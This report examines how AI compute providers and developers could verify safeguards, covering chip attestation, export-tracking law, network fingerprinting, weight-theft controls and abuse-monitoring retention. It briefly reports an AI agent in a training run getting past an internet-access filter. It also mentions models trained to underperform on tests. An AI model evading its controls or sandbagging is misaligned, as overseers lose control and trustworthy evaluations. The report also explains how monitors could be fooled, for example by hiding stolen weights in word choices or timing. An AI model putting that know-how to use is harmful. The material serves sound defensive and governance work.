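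On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require the software at all "neoclouds", or cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The aim is to let these customers prove the identity and location of their machines when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips and that the company would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) added that Nvidia had not given a starting date or the exact method for checking location during an audit.

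This is the closest existing example of a chip vendor making hardware evidence a condition of service. It is meant to stop smuggling, and the neoclouds it covers mostly rent compute to developers rather than develop models themselves. A developer renting from an enrolled neocloud could run any model with no safeguards, and the software would show only healthy chips in the right country.

Cloud companies can use the same technique for their own protection. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeated a Reuters report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracked its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. Alphabet owns those chips and the data centres they are in, so it doesn't need anyone's consent to install the software.

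### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering whether to require such checks. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require companies to use tracking technology or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

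The bill would instead require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a broad term covering site inspections, written statements from companies and location checks based on signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". A customer that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice. The same objection applies to any commercial audit on a published schedule.

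In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do the checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable, though a working tool doesn't show how well the method resists a customer trying to fool it.

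According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest of the bill's options. The system would be able to locate chips but not disable diverted ones. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

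Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. If it does, exporters will need a way to account for chips abroad, and a vendor could use the same data to check its own conditions. The law would not require anything of a developer that uses chips in an approved country, whatever it does with them.

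### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers want future chips to verify much more than firmware and location. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could observe the chip's work and sign claims about it.

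A cluster of guarantee processors might combine their evidence into a signed claim that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the training. The processors could also encrypt a model before it left the cluster, so that only other approved devices could decrypt it, and only with certain safeguards in place. A developer could then install its model on customers' premises with the safeguards still in force, and a provider would have evidence about safeguards on machines outside its own data centres.

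The guarantee processor could also enforce conditions that the chip must meet before it runs. These could be set by its owner or by a group of parties, such as several governments. One proposed condition is a firmware update every three months or so, with the chip blocked if the update doesn't arrive. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip.

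All of this depends on the enclosure withstanding attack by a government that physically possesses it. Petrie and colleagues also want the design to be open to inspection and the supply chain secure enough for every party to trust. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The proposal is mainly meant for agreements between states, so a commercial vendor that only wanted to discourage careless or mildly dishonest developers could accept a weaker enclosure.

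Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that every piece of data would have to pass through the guarantee processor, and that published work has not addressed how much this would slow the chip. It also estimates the size of a simpler design by Petrie, which spreads small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit would let its part of the chip run only while the chip had a valid computing allowance. Ten thousand circuits, at under 40,000 transistors each, would need fewer than 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. That estimate covers only space on the chip, not the cost of designing, testing and securing the circuits.

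Time is a larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full hardware metering, then another four years for enough of the chips to reach data centres. That is five and a half to eight years in total, so a provider writing conditions of service in 2026 can't count on full hardware metering.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

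A network device could collect evidence sooner, because it doesn't need a new chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one that would sit at the data centre's connection to the outside world and compute a hash, or fingerprint, of every message entering or leaving a cluster. The hashes would go to a verifier, and the operator would keep the messages. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching message to a secure facility. If the operator had altered or deleted the message, it couldn't produce one that matched.

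The facility would then rerun the declared work to check whether the model gave the recorded answer to the recorded request. It could also test the records against any rule the parties had agreed on, and the verifier would never read the plain text.

The designers paid particular attention to hidden messages. A dishonest operator could send data out through details that the hashes wouldn't capture, such as the exact timing of messages or the arbitrary numbers in their headers. To prevent this, the device would retime the messages and replace those numbers with random ones that the two parties had generated jointly. The operator might also fear that the device would leak the operator's secrets to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive component that copies a light signal, would let the operator watch the verifier's line and confirm that it carried only hashes.

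The verifier would not need to check every message. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. With 300 challenges, the chance falls to about 26%. The method is good at exposing a developer that routinely leaves some of its traffic out of its declared work, but it is much weaker against rare events. If one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 challenges have only about a 0.3% chance of catching one. A single user's request for help with a weapon would normally be that rare, and the challenges would not detect it anyway because its record would not be false.

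The operator has to store a great deal of data. Services that show an answer word by word may send each token (a word or piece of a word) in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging. A service that produces a trillion tokens would then have to store 200 terabytes of packaging, in addition to the text and the incoming requests. Sending several tokens in each message would reduce the packaging.

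Cankaya and colleagues have designed a demonstration device but not built it. They estimate that building one would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They assume that someone physically guards the site so that all traffic goes through the device. They also assume that rerunning a model reproduces its answers closely enough, which is difficult because small variations in AI computation can change the output. They acknowledge that users' requests could carry hidden data into the cluster. The device would not detect secret work whose results never leave the cluster, and it would provide no information about other clusters.

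A cloud company is well placed to install such a device because it owns the network connection and its staff control the building. It would still need the developer's agreement to store the traffic and a facility that both sides trusted to examine it, neither of which is part of a normal rental contract. The device could help show that a developer's records were complete, but it would not show whether the developer's monitor had handled the requests correctly.

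### Combining several kinds of evidence

The proposals have different weak points, so a verifier might combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws partly on interviews with 18 experts, sets out six layers of evidence. The first is security features built into the chips, including attestation. The second and third are taps on the network that connects the chips and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues limit the framework to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it wouldn't cover a small developer running a modified copy of an open-weight model.

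The framework distinguishes between checking the work a company declares and looking for work it doesn't declare. Chip certificates are better suited to the first task because they cover only the machines that produce them. Staff can help with both, because the people who build or run an undeclared cluster know it exists.

Using several checks helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose a cheating developer has a 30% chance of getting past each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the same flaw in a vendor's chips defeats the attestation and also falsifies the readings that the other two checks use, the chance may be close to 30%.

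Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build all six layers, but expect the three technical ones to remain evadable until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A commercial provider can't use intelligence services as a government can, but it could require a developer to let auditors interview staff and to protect employees who report problems. In Microsoft's case, people with inside knowledge had already supplied information missing from its own records.

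### What a chip cannot attest

No signature can show what a user intends. A security engineer testing a company's network and a criminal planning to break into it may send identical requests. The chip would process both the same way and could truthfully sign the same statement about each. Evidence about the user has to come from elsewhere, such as an identity check or a record of earlier requests.

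A chip also can't attest that a correctly loaded safeguard works. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general: a verifier may prove that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, but separate analysis is needed to tell whether the limit prevents the harm. A matching hash can show that the loaded abuse monitor is the one an auditor reviewed, but that monitor may still have faults the auditor missed.

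Hardware could narrow this gap by attesting to a test result. A developer could run an agreed set of dangerous requests through its monitor inside a protected machine, and the chip could sign the score along with the hash of the monitor. The provider would then know that this version caught, say, 970 of 1,000 requests. It would not know how well the monitor would handle requests that attackers invented later, or whether the developer had tuned the monitor to pass that test. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar problem for tests of a model's abilities, since a developer may deliberately train the model to perform badly. They think it is possible in principle to verify that this had not happened, but very hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

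## Controls against theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without abuse monitoring or identity checks. A compute provider that requires either safeguard therefore has reason to ask how well the developer protects the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want them. A thief avoids the cost of training, which outside estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the stolen copy requires the model's design, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and computing power, which is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

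RAND also argued that weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. Weights take up terabytes of storage, and few jobs require reading the whole file, while a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember.

### Who runs which controls

When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the developer and the provider each secure part of the system, an arrangement cloud companies call shared responsibility. The table shows who normally runs each control and the best proof the provider can get.

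| Control | Who runs it | Best proof for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and cameras | Provider | Its own records |
| Firmware on the machines | Provider | Its own records and attestation |
| Isolation between customers | Provider | Its own records and tests |
| Outer network | Provider | Its own traffic records |
| Staff access to the weights | Developer | Independent audit |
| Encryption keys | Developer | Provider's records if it stores the keys, otherwise an audit |
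| Developer's internal software | Developer | Attestation for software on rented machines, otherwise an audit |
| Checks on the developer's staff | Developer | Independent audit, with a warranty for the rest |

The division of controls is different for other kinds of provider. A landlord runs only the building and perhaps the network connection. A chip vendor runs none of these controls after the sale, though it supplies firmware updates. In a managed model service, the cloud company holds a working copy of the weights, so its own staff could steal them.

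A provider can check its own controls directly, but the developer can't see the provider's records, so developers also set conditions on providers. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic required partners that host its Claude models to have security equivalent to its own. The required controls included separation between systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, simulated attacks and an approval process for access to model deployments.

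The developer's controls are harder for a provider to check. Anthropic uses what it calls two-party control for staff access to weights. To get temporary access, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. An auditor could pick 50 entries from the access log and ask for the reason and approval behind each. This would show that the control worked for people who went through it, but not whether others could bypass it. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

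The provider can get better evidence if the developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the key in the provider's key-management service, which logs every request for the key. If the developer holds its own keys, as Amazon and Microsoft allow, the provider has no such record.

Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on staff computers and requires extra review of changes to sensitive code. Most of this happens on the developer's own systems, which the provider cannot see.

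Checks on staff are the hardest to verify, because an auditor can't confirm that an engineer with legitimate access will stay honest. An auditor can confirm that a developer vets its employees, or that 5.2% of them work on security, as Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic's standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it.

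### RAND's security levels

A provider that wants to require "good security" has to specify which attackers a system must withstand. RAND's 2024 report defines five numbered security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The table follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | What the system can do |
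|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs |
| SL2 | Likely stop most professional attacks that are opportunistic and take moderate effort |
| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

RAND based the levels on a review of published work and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. It divided attackers into five groups by their resources. It listed the ways an attacker could get at weights (38, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*) and asked experts how likely each group was to succeed with each one. It then drew up a benchmark of security measures for each level. The experts sometimes disagreed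 strongly, so the boundaries between levels reflect judgement more than measurement.

Other researchers have since adopted the scale. A later RAND report applies five matching levels to the know-how behind AI models and presents its framework as descriptive rather than prescriptive. Rinberg and colleagues present their work as a step from SL3 to SL4. Most of the recent effort concerns the top level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposed a national programme to reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centres. They argue that AI development needs its own security standards, which operators can update and which don't slow the work down too much.

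Developers' own commitments are more modest. Under the version of its safety policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic committed to protecting its most capable model against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, basic insiders, and state-sponsored attackers that use broad, untargeted methods. The commitment excluded states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It is close to SL3 but leaves out the insiders with the most access.

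The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to state which attackers their security is meant to withstand and to adopt matching measures. A compute provider could ask for the same statement, which would at least give an auditor a specific claim to test.

Ordinary security certificates don't show whether a particular kind of attacker would get in. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, but neither involves testing for that. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor examines whether the controls a company described worked over a period. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an organised process for managing security risks.

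A certificate is fair evidence for SL1 and some evidence for SL2, because amateurs and opportunists mostly exploit neglect that routine controls prevent. It is weak evidence for SL3, since an employee who abuses legitimate access may not break any certified control, and almost no evidence for SL4 or SL5, where attackers may use flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic evidently didn't think certificates were enough, because it described more than 100 new controls for its 2025 standard. Outside auditors who reviewed the initial design still suggested important improvements.

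A provider that wants evidence that a developer meets SL3 could ask for the results of simulated attacks, including some that start from an employee's account. If a skilled team tries for a month and fails, that is useful evidence that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail. No commercial testing team can replicate the abilities of a state intelligence agency, so a developer's claim to meet SL4 or SL5 would rest largely on expert judgement of its security design.

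### Limits on outbound traffic

A developer that serves a model has to send data out of the data centre to answer its customers, but the provider can limit how fast the data leaves. Weights are very large compared with text, so even a generous limit can make theft slow.

Take a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each. The file is 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Suppose the service sends a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. The time it takes to send as much data as the weights contain is

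10¹² bytes ÷ (1,000,000 × 4 bytes per second) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

If the provider capped outbound traffic at this normal rate, stealing the weights would take at least 2.9 days and would replace every real answer with stolen data, which customers would notice within minutes. If the cap were 25% above normal traffic to allow for busy periods, a careful thief would use only the spare 1 million bytes a second, and the theft would take 11.6 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter first would halve these times but make the stolen model somewhat worse.

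The result depends heavily on where the provider measures the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues allow for about 200 bytes of packaging per token when answers are sent word by word. With that packaging, the same million tokens a second would come to about 204 million bytes a second, and a cap set at that rate would let 1 terabyte out in about 82 minutes. The developer could avoid this by adding the packaging outside the protected network, so the cap would apply only to the tokens.

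The cap also has to cover the whole cluster. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which a limit on individual machines could easily miss. They distinguish this kind of theft, which ends before anyone can respond, from a leak lasting days or weeks, which gives security staff time to intervene. A leak that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer useful to a commercial rival, but an old model can still give dangerous help to someone who wants a weapon.

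Unlike staff vetting, a cap on outbound data is something a cloud company can run and verify without asking the developer for proof, because it owns the network connection. A landlord can do the same if it supplies the connection, but a chip vendor can't and would have to rely on an audit or a warranty.

Even so, the provider must allow some large transfers. Developers move weights between data centres, back them up and send them to other cloud companies, and each of these transfers looks like a theft. The provider would need a list of approved destinations and someone to approve each transfer, and a thief who took over an approved account could use the same route. A cap on transfers out of the data centre also doesn't cover weights kept elsewhere. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers'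 own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

Anthropic described its limits on outbound bandwidth as "preliminary" in 2025 and gave no figure for them. It considered them more experimental than its other new controls, most of which followed established practice. Setting the limits had an early benefit because it forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would have great difficulty taking the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

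Restrictions like these can also have gaps that their operators don't know about. In September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A cap on outbound data slows theft, but the provider can't use it to tell theft from normal service because it measures only volume. To make that distinction, somebody has to check whether the answers are what the model would have produced.

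### Checking that answers came from the model

Rinberg and colleagues, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, studied a thief who has taken over the server that runs the model. The thief can't send the weights out openly, so the server hides them in the model's answers. For example, where "big" and "large" would both fit, the compromised server writes "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account reads the bits from the answers. Each answer looks normal, so filters that search for long strings of numbers or improbable text won't catch it.

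The defence relies on the server's choices, which are supposed to be reproducible. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should get the same answer, so a thief who picks words to carry a message will sometimes have to produce a different one.

The check has three steps:

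1. A separate server logs every request, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ by more than honest errors would explain.

The verification server can do this with less computation than the original server because it already has the complete answer and can process all the tokens in a single pass. It also needs to check only a small sample of messages. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry stolen data, checking 0.02% of all messages would catch about 1,000 of the messages that do.

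Honest servers don't reproduce their answers exactly. Computers round off numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that this could happen at about 2% of tokens. A thief can disguise changes to these tokens as rounding errors.

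The verifier limits how much data a thief can send through a model's answers. If it would accept *n* different tokens at some point in an answer, the thief can send at most log₂ *n* bits by choosing among them, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the thief can send at most 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token on average. This is a simplification, since a thief might find requests that produce many more near-ties between tokens.

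In tests on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the check worked best on a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, where it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. Theft would then take at least 200 times as long, so the 2.9 days in the earlier example would become about 580 days.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's summary gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while a later passage gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The difference matters because the check judges each token separately. At a million tokens a second, even a 0.01% rate would produce 100 false alarms a second if the developer checked every token, or about 860 a day if it checked one in ten thousand. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine these signals into an alarm worth acting on.

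In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often the check found mismatched tokens in answers from honest servers. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one, so an alarm on any mismatch would be useless. They then examined mismatches where the two best tokens had clearly different scores, which rounding rarely explains.

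Their monitor adds up evidence over many answers, much like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. It starts with a stake of 1. Suppose honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch 10% of the time. The monitor might multiply its stake by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after each answer without one. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

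so the stake doesn't grow on average. If suspicious answers become more frequent, it grows quickly. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 200. A gambler whose bets are fair has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 times the original stake, however long the game lasts. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that they misjudged the honest rate, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the monitor.

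They tested the monitor on four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each. It raised the alarm in every stream where the thief didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. The 2025 paper hadn't specified an alarm rule, so they tested its method with an alarm that went off at the first token it rated dangerous. That alarm missed every one of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. This result shows that the earlier false-alarm figure, measured on single tokens, doesn't establish that a security team could run the method for months.

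A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can find the near-ties and change only those tokens. The monitor caught only some of these attacks. For one of the four models, it failed to detect any attack within 250 answers, including one that leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take more than eight years to leak from a service that sends a million tokens a second. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues claim that such rates could sufficiently slow the theft of whole models, but not that they protect small secrets.

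The monitor's guarantee also depends on the requests, the model and the serving software staying the same as when the developer measured the honest rate. Developers often change all three, and would then have to measure the rate again.

Both papers cover one route by which weights could leave the data centre. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals the hardware, that the thief can't send data through another channel, such as the timing of messages, and that the logs and the verification server are secure. They say their scheme isn't a sufficient defence on its own. They also note that it wouldn't catch a model that discloses its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted copy would produce the same answer.

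A compute provider can run this check itself only if it has the weights, as in a managed model service. When the provider only rents out infrastructure, the developer has to run the check. The provider could then ask for an attestation that the verification software is loaded, and for an auditor to confirm that someone investigates the alarms. Developers can use the same method to check a cloud company that hosts their model, if they receive the seeds and trustworthy logs.

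### Copies with several providers

Developers often store copies of the same weights with several cloud companies. Each company can check its own buildings and network, but a thief could still steal the weights from another company.

Suppose a developer uses three providers, and the chance of theft in a year is 1% at two of them and 5% at the third. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is

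1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%.

Without the third provider, the risk would be about 2%. The two careful providers can't reduce most of the total risk, because it comes from a competitor whose premises they can't inspect.

Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Claude was available from many Amazon and Google data centres, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. These companies also compete in AI. Habryka wrote that if a senior executive at one of them ordered it, the company's own staff could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights from memory. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so he concluded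 that it was probably breaking that policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy didn't cover this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders, who in his view included people with authorised access at partner companies. Habryka thought "insider" meant Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would take in 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this, saying he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic.

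They also disagreed about the motive. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Another critic said that such a theft would be a felony and that a company like Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka agreed that theft was unlikely, and guessed at a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the possible scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The legal and commercial risks to the cloud company are a strong deterrent.

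The argument about proof is stronger than the argument about motive. Outsiders couldn't check the assurance Clinton gave in reply, and Habryka said he was sceptical "given just your word". A developer also has to rely largely on assurances from its providers. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had access to camera footage or tamper-proof entry logs for every machine holding its weights, or could verify those records if it did. Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem, but the machine's operator is best placed to physically attack the protected memory. Habryka added that data centres had not yet adopted most of the confidential computing measures that Anthropic itself recommended.

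A provider that makes weight protection a condition of service can't fix a weakness at another provider, but it can ask the developer to disclose where copies of the weights are stored. As with an abuse monitor, the developer could back its list of sites with a warranty and an auditor's check, and could also warrant that every site meets the same security standard. The provider can partly check the list against its own traffic records and ask about any unexplained transfer, such as a terabyte sent from the cluster to a destination that isn't listed. But if the developer uploads the weights to each provider from its own premises, the first provider's records won't show the transfer to the second.

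## Serving the model only through a monitored interface

As long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, anyone who wants to misuse the model has to send it requests, which the developer can examine. A compute provider that makes a monitored interface a condition of service must check whether every request passes through the abuse monitor. The provider already knows this if it runs the model itself, but needs evidence from the developer if it only rents out the machines.

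### The path of a request

A request usually starts in an app or a company's own software. It travels encrypted over the internet to a gateway, the server that receives requests from outside. The gateway decrypts the request, checks that the sender has an account and forwards the text to the model. The answer goes back the same way.

An abuse monitor can examine requests before they reach the model and answers before they leave the gateway. At both points it normally relies on classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, and it can block the exchange immediately. It can also analyse stored requests and answers later, when it can no longer block them but can compare them with one another.

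Anthropic, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), argued that this later comparison is necessary because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. A monitor that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. A simple case is a user who splits a break-in into ten harmless questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same point and adds that some users repeatedly probe the safeguards or disguise a threat as routine research.

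Comparing exchanges requires storing them, and many business customers don't want anyone else to store their data. Developers and cloud companies have long offered such customers "zero data retention", a promise to delete requests and answers once the model has replied. Much of what cloud companies can monitor depends on which customers have this exemption.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep

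In a managed model service, the cloud company runs the gateway and the model, so it can run the monitor too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such a service, called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each developer's models in separate accounts that the developer can't enter. In April 2026 AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automatic, with classifiers sorting requests and answers by type of harm and no employee reading them.

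The rules now differ by model. The table lists the main ones, taken from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a Microsoft privacy page, and Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*.

| Service and models | What the company keeps | Who may review it | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: OpenAI's models, except its open-weight ones | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers can ask for zero retention |
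| Amazon: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, then possibly Amazon staff if a classifier flags it | Eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026 |
| Microsoft: models it runs itself, including OpenAI's | Samples for human review, after signs of abuse | AI models, then Microsoft staff if necessary | Approved customers avoid storage and human review |
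| Google: "Advanced AI" | All requests and answers, for up to 60 days | Automated systems, then Google staff if necessary | Customers may have no way to opt out |

Amazon enforces its retention rules in software. As AWS's *Data retention* explains, each customer chooses a setting, from "none" up to one that permits human review by AWS, and each model requires a minimum setting. If a customer with the setting "none" sends a request to Claude Fable 5, Bedrock returns an error without running the model, so nobody has to check afterwards whether the customer complied with the condition. Amazon doesn't store everything even under the most permissive setting, since older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 don't require storage.

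AWS has people review content on Bedrock only for models whose developers require it, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. In June 2026, AWS had a setting that let it share customers' data with the developers of certain models. Amazon has since taken over the review and keeps the data inside its own systems, so developers now have to rely on Amazon to know whether the review happens.

Microsoft filters requests and answers as the model processes them. Separately, its algorithms look for recurring signs of abuse, and when they find some, other AI models review a sample of the customer's exchanges. Microsoft employees review exchanges only if necessary, looking up each one by number from a secured computer with temporary approval from a manager. For models that customers run in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there.

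A cloud company may sell a model that another company runs. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, when Microsoft sells access to Claude models, it handles identity, billing and the interface that customers' software connects to, while Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Microsoft would therefore need evidence from Anthropic about any monitoring that happens next to the model, much as a rental provider would need it from a customer.

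### Exemptions

Microsoft lets customers with sensitive data apply for "modified abuse monitoring". It does not store approved customers' exchanges for abuse monitoring or have people read them, though automated review may continue. If that review finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review. Customers can check in their account settings that storage is off. Google's rules for ordinary models are looser. Google Cloud says customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from request logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption.

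Developers that serve their own models make similar exceptions. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out of them. Those customers are then responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may withdraw the exemption for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

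A rental provider that requires a developer to "monitor all traffic" would have to decide whether that includes customers exempt from monitoring. These are often large, established companies that are unlikely to be attackers. But Anthropic reported in September that some recent misuse involved stolen logins belonging to business customers. Stolen logins are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. A provider could at least ask how many customers are exempt, what share of traffic they account for and which checks still apply to them.

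Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026, also applied to customers who had zero retention through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's help pages. Many companies in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored exchanges in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic planned to roll out the system in stages from autumn 2026.

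OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also lets the customer hold the stored exchanges. When the automated system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but not the content, and can use these to decide whether to act. The customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

These designs make it harder for an outsider to check the monitoring, because an auditor would need each customer's permission to read a sample of exchanges. They also change who acts on a warning. In Anthropic's design, a customer with a stolen login would have good reason to investigate, but a customer responsible for the misuse would be investigating itself. OpenAI's design is less exposed to this problem because OpenAI gets its own signal and can enforce its rules without the customer's help.

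### Google's addendum

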